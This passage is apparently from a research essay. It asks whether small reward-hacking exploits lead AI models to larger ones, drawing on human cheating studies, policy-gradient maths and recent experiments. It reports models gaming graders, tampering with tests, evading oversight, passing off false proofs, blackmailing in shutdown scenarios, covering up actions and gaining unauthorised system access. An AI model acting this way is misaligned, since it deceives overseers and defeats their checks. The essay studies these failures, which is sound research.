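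The table below applies this idea to the payments in Welsh and colleagues' puzzle experiment, treating each round as one chance to cheat. It uses 100 invented people and assumes that each act of cheating doubles the amount a person can excuse.

| Most a person can excuse at the start | People | Cheat for $2.50 without earlier steps? | Cheat for $2.50 after offers of $0.25 and $1.00? |
|---|---|---|---|
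| Nothing | 50 | No | No |
| $0.50 | 20 | No | No |
| $0.75 | 15 | No | Yes |
| $3.00 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

People who can at first excuse taking up to 75 cents take the 25 cents, which raises their limit to $1.50. They then take the dollar, which raises it to $3.00, so they also take the $2.50. People whose limit starts at 50 cents take the first two amounts too, but their limit reaches only $2.00, so they don't take the $2.50.

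The gradual steps double the final rate of cheating from 15% to 30%, but 85 of the 100 people do the same thing in the last round with or without them. Offering $2.50 three times in a row would leave the rate at 15%, because those who refuse it once never begin to change. This matches the result in Welsh and colleagues' constant-pay arm, but the match is not evidence that the model is true, because its numbers are invented and others would give different patterns.

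The model does make a testable prediction. If the offer jumped straight from 25 cents to $2.50, people whose limit started at 75 cents would have a limit of only $1.50 when the large offer came, and would refuse it. Leaving out the middle step should therefore remove the slippery-slope effect. If people cheat more in the gradual arm only because they have learned that nobody checks, leaving out that step should matter much less.

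Real experiments also seem to change some people's behavior but not others'. We can roughly estimate how many people changed from Reeck and Ariely's figures on continuous cheating, if we assume that a condition that increased cheating overall didn't make anyone more honest.

| Comparison | Cheat continuously in either condition | Depends on the condition | In neither condition |
|---|---|---|---|
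| Gradual or abrupt opportunities | 6.5% | 19.6% | 73.9% |
| Seeing earnings or counts of answers | 10.3% | 34.7% | 55.0% |
| Always losing or always winning, fourth round | 26.2% | 39.8% | 34.0% |

Each condition had about 40 to 50 people, so the figures in the middle column could be off by 15 to 20 percentage points. They still suggest that most people in the comparison of gradual and abrupt opportunities would have ended up in the same category with either sequence.

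Criminologists have looked for differences in how strongly past offending affects people's later offending, with little success. Paternoster and colleagues studied 838 young men released from training schools in North Carolina and divided them into early and late starters. They tried several ages as the dividing line, but a recent arrest affected the two groups differently only when the line was 15, and the difference was small. Perhaps past offending affects nearly everyone to a similar degree. But if it mainly affects people near a threshold, comparing the more crime-prone half with the less crime-prone half could easily miss the difference, because many people near the threshold would be in the middle of the range and so split between the two halves.

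## What happens when AI models are rewarded for small exploits

Unlike any two people, two copies of an AI model start out identical. If a developer rewards one copy for small exploits and trains the other without them, pre-existing differences can't explain why the two later behave differently. Training involves some chance, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison several times. Researchers have begun to run roughly this kind of experiment, and the results give some support to both the path-dependent and the prior-driven accounts.

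### From a first exploit to deliberate gaming

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. Sometimes it gives a high score to work that its designers would reject, and training then strengthens whatever produced that work.

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a very capable model called Alex using rewards based on people's scores. Cotra expects Alex to end up "playing the training game", Cotra's phrase for training gaming, because honesty sometimes earns less reward, for example when the people scoring Alex are wrong about the facts. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as gaming, and only if dishonesty never earned extra reward during training.

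In the *Appendices* to the essay, Cotra describes how a single act of tampering could lead to more. If Alex once tampered with its own scores, even as an experiment, the reward would strengthen whatever inclination had led it to try. A later penalty might not reverse this, because Alex might learn only to avoid the kinds of tampering people were likely to discover.

On the path-dependent account, a model that earns reward from several small exploits may learn what they have in common, which is that attending to what the grader checks earns reward. It then needs less further change to start gaming its training deliberately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that early exploits make later ones easier to discover. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) suggests that a model trained on people's ratings may come to pursue something like human approval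 before it understands how its training works. Once it does understand, a small change might be enough to shift its aim from approval to the ratings themselves.

Early training could also discourage a model from cheating. A weak model that tries a trick, gets caught and loses reward might acquire a lasting aversion to tricks, much as children whose parents catch them stealing usually grow up to be adults who don't steal. Cotra rejects this argument, partly because the aversion would have to survive large and consistent rewards for deception.

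All of this assumes that a model's training history has lasting effects. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) contrasts high path dependence, where similar training runs can produce very different models, with low path dependence, where they all reach much the same solution. There is evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT given the same further training sometimes performed very differently on new material, but models learning arithmetic can perform poorly for a long time and then settle reliably on the correct method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

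Carlsmith points out that results like the one with BERT don't show that order matters, since the copies may have differed because of chance differences at the start. Training the same model on the same tasks in a different order would be a better test. Carlsmith guesses that the route training takes does matter and that this makes scheming more likely, but also raises a difficulty for any account that relies on small steps. Training changes a model a little at a time, and each change has to increase reward. It is easy to imagine a series of exploits that each earn slightly more reward than the last, but harder to see how a model could become a schemer that way. A model whose goal is to get gold coins in the current task would have to develop the goal of getting them for all time, and a partial change may not increase reward. So small exploits might lead to large ones without leading to scheming.

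On the prior-driven account, early exploits matter much less. Before reinforcement learning starts, a model has learned to predict enormous amounts of text, including stories about cheating and research papers on how developers train models. It may already know what a grader is and how people fool one. Cotra makes this argument too, and thinks Alex might start maximising reward almost immediately, so comparing it to an impressionable child is a mistake. If this is right, models should exploit tasks before anyone has rewarded them for it, and rewarding small exploits first should add little.

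### Why a rare exploit might need easier ones first

Training can only reinforce what a model actually does. Suppose that a serious exploit would earn full reward, but the model tries it only once in a million attempts, and the training run lasts for 100,000 attempts. If *p* is the chance of the exploit on each attempt and *N* is the number of attempts, the chance that it appears at least once is

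1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

which here is about 9.5%. In nine runs out of ten, the exploit never appears, so training can't reinforce it.

Now suppose the model first earns reward for milder exploits, and this raises the chance of the serious one a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 per attempt. It should then appear about ten times in 100,000 attempts. The chance that it never appears falls to about one in 22,000.

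A single rewarded appearance might not be enough to make the exploit common. Suppose each one doubles the chance of another. If the chance starts at one in 10,000, the model needs about 10,000 attempts to produce the first appearance, 5,000 more for the second, 2,500 more for the third, and so on. The exploit then becomes common after about 20,000 attempts. If the chance starts at one in a million, this would take about two million attempts, twenty times the length of the run.

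The milder exploits make a big difference only if the serious one starts out rare but not too rare.

| Starting rate of the serious exploit | Chance it appears in 100,000 attempts | Chance after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In the last row, the serious exploit appears anyway. So would a one-in-a-million exploit in a run of 100 million attempts, which should include about 100 of them. The two accounts therefore disagree partly about how often models try serious exploits before being rewarded for mild ones.

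They also disagree about how much the mild exploits raise that rate. The hundredfold rise is a made-up figure, and a smaller rise would matter much less. If mild exploits only doubled the rate, the chance of a one-in-a-million exploit appearing would rise from 9.5% to 18%.

### Discovery and order in real training runs

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues that resemble the sampling example. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on four tasks, each with a deliberate weakness. Almost all the models learned to cheat without being told to. In two of the tasks, models came across the exploit by chance, earned reward for it and used it more and more.

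Chen's team then tested whether learning one exploit affected what a model learned next. Models that had learned one exploit generally did better at others and discovered new ones faster. The path-dependent account predicts this, so these results are among the best evidence for it. But a model might also learn to explore more effectively from any long period of reinforcement learning. Ruling this out requires a comparison with models trained for just as long on tasks without an exploitable weakness.

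The order of the training tasks can change when exploits begin. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method for predicting this before an expensive training run, and tests it by training models on the same coding tasks in eight orders. One order was random, three followed simple rules (such as putting the tasks most open to exploits early or late), and four were designed by hand to delay exploits. The predicted and actual starting times had a rank correlation of 0.79, and exploits began later under the orders chosen with the method.

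This is the kind of evidence Carlsmith asked for, but it shows only a delay. Models in two training runs could start exploiting their graders at different times and end up equally bad. A delay still helps developers who plan to stop training as soon as exploits appear, because the model has longer to learn honest solutions.

Early rewards may also keep a model on one strategy without leading it to anything worse. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained small models on simple grid games. Each game has a visible score, which the model receives as reward, and some also have a hidden score for what the designers want. Training raised the visible score but did not improve the hidden one, and sometimes lowered it. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering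 a safer one. If so, the outcome of training can depend on which strategy a model finds first. This path dependence differs from escalation because the models kept doing the same thing.

### Training GPT-4.1 on minor exploits

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible", because earlier studies found that simple gaming spread to direct tampering with the reward only at low rates and in artificial conditions. A separate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 looked at how minor exploits affect serious ones.

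The researchers used another model to write 8,993 short tasks. Each task included an explanation of how the tested model's reward would depend on its actions, and a clear statement that the available exploit was unethical and forbidden. The least harmful exploits involved sending a few phone users an unauthorised notification, and the most harmful involved murder. Some tasks also included oversight that the model would have to evade. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the finished model further) on one kind of exploit and tested it on another.

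| Fine-tuned on exploits that | Tested on exploits that | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do minor harm | Do serious harm | 28% | 78% |
| Face no oversight | Require evading oversight | 23% | 50% |

The fine-tuning tasks in the first row contained no seriously harmful exploits, so the model wasn't just repeating acts it had seen there. The increase was larger for GPT-4.1 than for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which gives no reason to expect more capable models to generalize less from small exploits.

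But the experiment tested only part of the path-dependent account. GPT-4.1 learned by imitating exploits the researchers supplied, not by finding exploits and being rewarded for them. Serious exploits were also common from the start. At a starting rate of 28%, a model in reinforcement learning would produce one within its first few attempts, without needing to learn milder ones first. The researchers also didn't compare gradual and abrupt training, for example by fine-tuning one copy on increasingly harmful exploits and another on serious exploits from the start.

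The rise from 28% to 78% is about a ninefold increase in the odds. If the odds of the one-in-a-million exploit also rose ninefold, the chance of it appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts would go from 9.5% to about 60%. Nobody knows whether they would. Making a common behaviour more common may be quite different from getting a model to try something it almost never does.

All the tasks had a similar structure, so the model may partly have learned that the forbidden option is the right answer to this kind of puzzle. The researchers included tasks where cheating couldn't increase the reward, which should help distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that simply misbehaves. When people checked a sample, only 64% of those tasks worked as intended, compared with 88% of the tasks where cheating could increase the reward. The results depend mainly on this second group.

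### A partial replication outside production training

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its coding environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, a result researchers call emergent misalignment. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Anthropic's training environments or the Claude models' weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt it with public tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family.

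The models practised on coding problems whose grading had known weaknesses. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses but asked the models not to exploit them. All four models learned to exploit them anyway under most training settings.

In another version, the instructions didn't mention the weaknesses, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A likely reason is that the GPT-OSS models rarely or never tried the exploits without a reminder, so training had little or nothing to reinforce. When the researchers combined the documents with instructions that did mention the weaknesses, all four learned to cheat.

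Wider misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. The results for the Olmo models that had learned about the weaknesses only from documents were:

| Model | Run | Overall misalignment score | Rate on a test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B | 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B | 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B | 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

The framing test accounts for most of the overall score. On the three other tests that Golechha and colleagues list for these runs, the rates were between 1.5% and 15%. They also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the weaknesses removed. Misalignment clearly rose in Olmo 32B relative to its comparison model. The increase was less certain in Olmo 7B because its comparison model also became slightly worse. In the version that combined documents and instructions, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned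 than its comparison models.

In the larger model of each family, training on the documents alone raised the overall misalignment score, which differs from Anthropic's result. This fits the prior-driven account better than the path-dependent one, because the models had been trained on text about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it.

In some runs, the researchers penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour. These models still learned to cheat, but they more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. They also showed less misalignment than models that discussed the exploit openly. Perhaps cheating spreads more when a model reasons about its grader than when it has merely memorised a trick. But the penalty discourages every kind of change, so it might have reduced misalignment whatever the model wrote.

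### Gaming with no deliberate training on exploits

Some models from the big developers often cheat without extra training by researchers. The team that ran the GPT-4.1 experiment also tried its tasks on other models as their developers had released them. On tasks where cheating required both causing serious harm and evading oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated successfully more than half the time. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and three other Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so less than 10% of the time.

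These gaps are as large as the one that fine-tuning produced in GPT-4.1. They may reflect stable differences like those between people, but they may also come from the models' long training histories, which outsiders can't inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.0 may have cheated more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its developer accidentally rewarded more exploits during its training, which would support the path-dependent account. Some models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

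Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied the cause more directly by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They built eight test settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a sales assistant can't reach its quota with valid sales. Every leading model they tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated the most and the Claude models the least.

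The researchers then tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and coding. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. So the earlier models already cheated at times, as the prior-driven account predicts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made the cheating considerably worse.

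The training may have rewarded the models for exploits they found in their coding tasks, or it may have made them more inclined to cheat by teaching them to solve problems honestly but persistently. The second model in each pair was also more capable, and some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ask whether cheating increases smoothly during training or jumps at certain points, but leave the question to future work. Testing versions of a model saved at many stages of training would help answer it.

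Çağatan and Zhao also tested four larger models on their grid games without training them. In one game, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible score of 28.1 but a hidden score of only 13.4. Some of this apparent gaming was probably confusion, since the prompts didn't explain the purpose of the games. When the researchers told one of the Qwen models the purpose of a racing game, its average hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below the maximum of about 45. Another Qwen model did very well in a game about accepting shutdown, but only because it had misread a symbol on the grid.

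### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start cheating because of what it sees other models do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade bypassing the test and invited them to report it instead.

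Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams where agents could see each other's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who saw them (34%) cheated anyway. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also supplies a working method, and that rejection removes only the permission.

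Even the first cheats depended heavily on what agents knew about the grading. A third of agents in the first teams cheated before their teammates had produced any work for them to see. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. The experiment had not rewarded these agents for any exploit, so describing the grader was enough to make many of them game it.

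The cheating carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. This looks like the state dependence that psychologists have tried to find in people, but it depended on continuing the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The experiment didn't change the models' weights, so anything an agent had learned from the first problem was in its context. Agents copied a cheat more often when it was presented as a teammate's (84 of 84) than when the same cheat was presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84).

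Vaid tested larger groups by placing one agent that persistently cheated in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In smaller teams, warnings worked far better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

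The effect also varied between models. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the pattern held for the other OpenAI models and two small open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. So social pressure alone doesn't make every model cheat, and training presumably explains some of the difference.

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread in an experiment that wasn't designed to study it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them that the system would detect any cheating. The agents could message each other and read every proof the system accepted. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent discovered that it could get false proofs past the grader. Within half an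 hour, the agents had used false proofs to pass the other 34.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine disregarded the rules outright, and five refused at first but later cheated. One of the five decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff" after watching others cheat without consequences. Another 24 objected, for instance by warning their colleagues or filing complaints, and the other 62 never noticed the cheating. The rules also put pressure on honest agents, because each problem belonged permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof.

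The five agents that first refused to cheat and later submitted false proofs are the closest example here of a slide into cheating, but The Next Web mentions no smaller cheat in between. All 100 agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different assigned personas, so the differences between those that cheated, those that objected and those that did neither must have come from the personas, from chance or from what each agent happened to see.

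## Which human mechanisms have a counterpart in AI training

The five DeepMind agents that first refused to cheat and then did so behaved much like hesitant employees in a corrupt office, but similar behaviour can have different causes. Anyone who uses the human findings to predict what models will do is arguing by analogy:

1. Some mechanism leads people from small cheating to larger cheating.
2. Training a model with rewards involves the same mechanism.
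3. A model rewarded for small exploits will therefore move on to larger ones.

The evidence that small cheating leads people to larger cheating is weak, because the experiments on escalation were small and none isolated its cause. Each human mechanism also needs to be checked separately for a counterpart in AI training. Even if people do escalate and the mechanisms do have counterparts, it might not follow that small gaming leads to larger gaming in a model, because whatever holds people back from larger cheating may be weaker or stronger in a model.

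| Mechanism in people | Closest counterpart in a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that cheating pays | Reinforcement of exploits that earn reward | Shown |
| Fading guilt | Reward wearing down a learned reluctance | Absent as a fading emotion |
| Justification | Excuses in the model's written reasoning | Plausible |
| A changed view of oneself | A shift in the character the model plays | Plausible, with some direct evidence |
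| Hiding an earlier lie | Cover-ups in long tasks or saved records | Absent without memory, plausible with it |
| Copying others | Copying other agents' visible work | Shown within a conversation |

A model could also escalate without any of these mechanisms. Stories and textbooks often describe embezzlers who started with petty cash. A model trained on such text may predict that a character who has cheated once will cheat again on a larger scale, and may follow that pattern when it plays the character. It could do this even if small cheating did not lead to larger cheating in people, because it learned the pattern from what people write about cheating.

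Anthropic's "persona selection model" gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the company's view, AI assistants behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work to make them do so. But long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code could move a model away from any human character, which would make human patterns a poorer guide to its behaviour.

### Learning that cheating pays

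The most basic method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, changes a model's weights after each attempt:

*θ* ← *θ* + *α*(*R* − *b*) ∇log *π*(*y*|*x*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model makes attempt *y* at task *x*, and *R* is the reward. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The update makes the attempt more likely if it earns more than a typical reward, *b*, and less likely if it earns less. The learning rate, *α*, sets the size of the update.

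Suppose a model has a single weight and chooses an exploit with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶿ), and otherwise makes an honest attempt. If the exploit earns *R*ₑ and the honest attempt earns *R*ₕ, the average change in *θ* per attempt is

*αp*(1 − *p*)(*R*ₑ − *R*ₕ)

Nothing changes on average if the model never tries the exploit or if both choices earn the same reward. When the exploit earns more, the average push on *θ* towards it is about 25 times stronger at an exploit rate of 50% than at 1%. The exploit rate rises about 640 times faster, because the same change in *θ* also moves a probability near 50% further than a small one. The same training process can therefore produce a long period with little exploitation and then a surge, so a researcher could not conclude from the surge alone that the model had acquired a new aim.

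When training rewards an exploit, the update directly changes the model's tendency to exploit, whether or not the model represents any fact about the grader. This is a counterpart to human participants learning that cheating is rewarded, except that a participant who discovers that nobody checks has learned a fact and can still decide to be honest.

The slippery slope also requires a small exploit to make a different, larger one more likely. If *y*′ is the larger exploit, on task *x*′, then for a small step

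change in log *π*(*y*′|*x*′) ≈ *α*(*R* − *b*) ∇log *π*(*y*|*x*) · ∇log *π*(*y*′|*x*′)

The final product is positive if the two exploits depend on the same weights in the same way, zero if they depend on unrelated weights, and negative if strengthening one weakens the other. So the mathematics explains why a rewarded exploit becomes more common, but whether it leads to anything worse depends on how the model represents the two exploits.

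Researchers have started to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to make them testable.

A model's exploits may escalate during training because the model has become more capable, rather than because of its earlier exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* arranges exploits in four ascending levels: padding answers, inventing plausible reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests. It links the higher levels to greater capability. Similarly, offending can rise in adolescence for reasons unrelated to earlier offences. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable models with different histories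 of exploits.

### Guilt and rewards for outward behaviour

A model would escalate the way Garrett and colleagues think people do only if cheating carried an internal penalty, even when nobody noticed, and repetition shrank that penalty. Standard rewards include no such penalty. Some AI safety researchers call these rewards behaviourist, after the psychologists who studied outward behaviour and ignored thoughts and feelings. The grader scores an answer, an action or its result, so an undetected exploit gets the same reward as the honest work it imitates.

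Suppose honest attempts earn 0.5 on average because the task is hard, an undetected exploit earns 1 and a detected one earns −1. If the grader detects a share *q* of exploits, an exploit earns 1 − 2*q* on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns when *q* is below 25%. If the grader detected 20% of exploits, training would make them more common even though it penalised every detected one. With better detection, a model that could recognise unwatched situations might still gain by using exploits only in those.

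Pessimists conclude that behaviourist rewards will eventually produce models that scheme. In their view, penalising a capable model or setting traps for it teaches it which violations get caught, but doesn't remove its desire to break the rules. Reinforcement learning already teaches models rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Training may therefore not settle on "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice".

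Critics reply that overseers only have to be good enough that the model cannot systematically exploit them, and that they could improve along with the model. They add that a long-term plan to seize power would get no reward if training rewards only what happens within a short task. The pessimists answer that a capable planner can have goals that extend far beyond the period over which it was rewarded, as a child can have a 30-year career plan. This debate is mainly about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, whereas today's language models get much of theirs from predicting text.

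The pessimists argue that human social instincts respond partly to what people are thinking, so even a secret lie can feel bad. If so, people's rewards include a restraint that an ordinary grader does not provide, and the analogy with people may be too optimistic about models.

A model can still have something like reluctance to cheat, which may come from the text it learned from or from its developer training it to refuse. Rewarding exploits can then make it refuse less often, which would look like fading guilt from the outside. An experiment could test whether reward or repetition causes the change by having a model exploit a task many times while giving exploits and honest attempts the same reward. The policy-gradient formula predicts no average change in the model's behavior, however often it exploits the task. If repetition alone weakens restraint, as it may have done in the penny-jar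 experiment, exploits should become more common even with equal rewards.

### Excuses that spread and excuses that contain

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes an excuse, exploits a task and earns reward, the training update makes the whole sequence more likely, including the excuse. The model could then use the same excuse for something worse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fictional test in which a model faces being shut down. In its reasoning, the model calls using an engineer's affair as leverage an "ethical gray area" and then notes that the stakes are high.

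Such reasoning has also appeared outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The other was a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents happened during security evaluations in which the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards. They show that models can reason their way to a violation, but they don't show that earlier excuses made later violations larger.

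Researchers may also find a model's excuses harder to read in future. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A training method called inoculation prompting seems to contradict the idea that excuses encourage escalation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers with an unwanted trait, using an instruction that asked for the trait, then tested the model without the instruction. In a simple case, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

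Researchers trained models on three narrow sets of examples that normally lead to broad misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes, such as for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so a model could write insecure code without becoming generally hostile.

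Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so the model needs to change less in general. In the one-weight model, for example, training has to move *θ* by about 9.2 to raise the probability of a trait from 1% to 99%. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, training has to move *θ* by only about 1.7 to reach 99%.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the instruction described users asking for code but didn't mention its errors, and it didn't prevent broad misalignment. In the other, the researchers taught a small model to write in capitals when it was "Alice" and in Spanish when it was "Bob". An instruction that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

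Excuses in people and inoculation in models are less opposed than they look. A person can carry an excuse such as "everyone does it" into the next situation, but the inoculating instruction is a reason for the behaviour only during training, and researchers then remove it. A closer human comparison is an actor who plays a thief or a poker player who bluffs, since neither has much reason to conclude that they are dishonest.

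The two lines of research also measure different things. Welsh and colleagues measured cheating while participants could still use their excuses, whereas Tan and colleagues measured behaviour after removing the instruction. When they gave an inoculated model a related instruction, "You write insecure code", it could still show broad misalignment, although that sentence was not in its training and doesn't ask for hostility. In both people and models, then, unwanted behaviour may be more common while something in the situation permits it.

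Cognitive dissonance theory predicts an effect like inoculation in people. It holds that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done, but less so when an outside pressure, such as a large payment, explains the act. An experimenter could test this by ordering some participants to inflate their puzzle scores, letting others choose whether to, and then giving everyone a new task with no instruction. If cheating under orders leads to less cheating on the new task than cheating by choice does, the contradiction disappears. The analysis would have to include everyone in each group, not only those who cheated.

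Tan and colleagues trained their models to imitate supplied answers, so their results don't show how well inoculation works when a model discovers exploits and earns reward for them.

### What a model learns about its own character

A person who cheats may come to think "I'm someone who cheats" and then act accordingly. Tan and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when a model detects bad intent in its training examples and moves away from its usual helpful character. On this account, the inoculating instruction explains the intent, so the model's character changes less. But training on odd tastes, which aren't malicious, also produced misalignment. Perhaps the model learned only that it was playing an unusual character, and associated other unusual traits with it.

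Identical fine-tuning can also lead models to adopt different values, depending on their earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by giving models different documents about how they were meant to behave before fine-tuning them. If this holds for exploits too, the effect of a small exploit would depend on what the model already associates with its own character, as the effect of a small theft might depend on how a person already sees themselves.

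Models seem less unified than the word "self-image" suggests. Kutasov and colleagues tested the same model under different names and found that it misbehaved much more when it wasn't called Claude. After training on documents about Claude's character, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. A person using a false name still has the same conscience, but a model's restraint may depend partly on which character the prompt leads it to play.

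There is no evidence here that models limit their cheating to protect a self-image, as people seem to. Without that motive, a model could take the largest rewarded exploit immediately. So although a counterpart to a changed self-view is plausible, it would explain how misbehaviour spreads, not why it would start small.

### Hidden debts and copied methods

In falsified accounts, this year's lie has to cover last year's as well, which requires a record that lasts from year to year. Training usually consists of separate episodes, so a model that fakes a test result in one episode has no fake result to defend in the next. In the earlier accounting formula, the amount carried over resets to zero with each episode, so the misstatement never grows. Reinforcement can strengthen the habit of covering up, but that is different from having to cover an earlier lie.

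The mechanism becomes plausible in long tasks, where an agent that reports a failed test as passed may later have to falsify a summary that relies on that result. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the unwanted behaviours that real AI systems have shown, though covering up one action need not lead to a larger violation. The record can also be outside the model. If one agent leaves a false result in a shared program, a new agent can inherit the problem, as new staff inherited the duplicated claims at the pharmacy. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents either their old files or clean ones.

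Vaid's experiments make it easier to argue that imitation has a counterpart in AI, but the copying in them depended mostly on what was in the agent's conversation. Imitation would change a model lastingly only if a developer trained it on the copied work.

Models can pass on traits in a way that has no obvious human equivalent. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model by training on outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Tan and colleagues found early evidence that inoculation can block this transfer. Corrupt human groups also insult or exclude people who resist, but this pressure may not affect a model, which need not have any wish to belong. The human findings on imitation may therefore leave out some of the ways traits spread between models and exaggerate others.

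### Starting tendencies and trained character

A model's tendencies after it has learned to predict text are the nearest thing it has to a person's disposition before an experiment. In training on human preferences, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the objective as maximising average reward minus *β* times a measure of that distance. If training finds the best solution,

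final odds of an exploit = starting odds × *e*^(extra reward/*β*)

With an extra reward of 1 and *β* at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 22,000. An exploit that starts with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance ends at about 2%, one that starts at 1 in 10,000 ends at 69%, and one that starts at 1 in 100 ends above 99%.

The order of training does not appear in this formula, which favours the prior-driven account. But real training may stop before reaching the best solution or never try a rare exploit. A developer could also replace the reference with the latest model after each stage. The penalty would then measure each change against a model that had already drifted, much as NASA's engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. Any of these departures from the ideal case could introduce path dependence.

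Developers can measure differences in models' tendencies, as psychologists do with people. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 conversations to compare models on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. The values a model expresses might work like answers to a personality questionnaire, but researchers would have to show that they predict exploits.

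Kutasov and colleagues studied when a trained character carries over to new situations. They concluded that Claude 4's blackmail in fictional tests came mainly from gaps in its safety training. That training was mostly conversations, so when the model had to act with tools, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from text. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

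| Further training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

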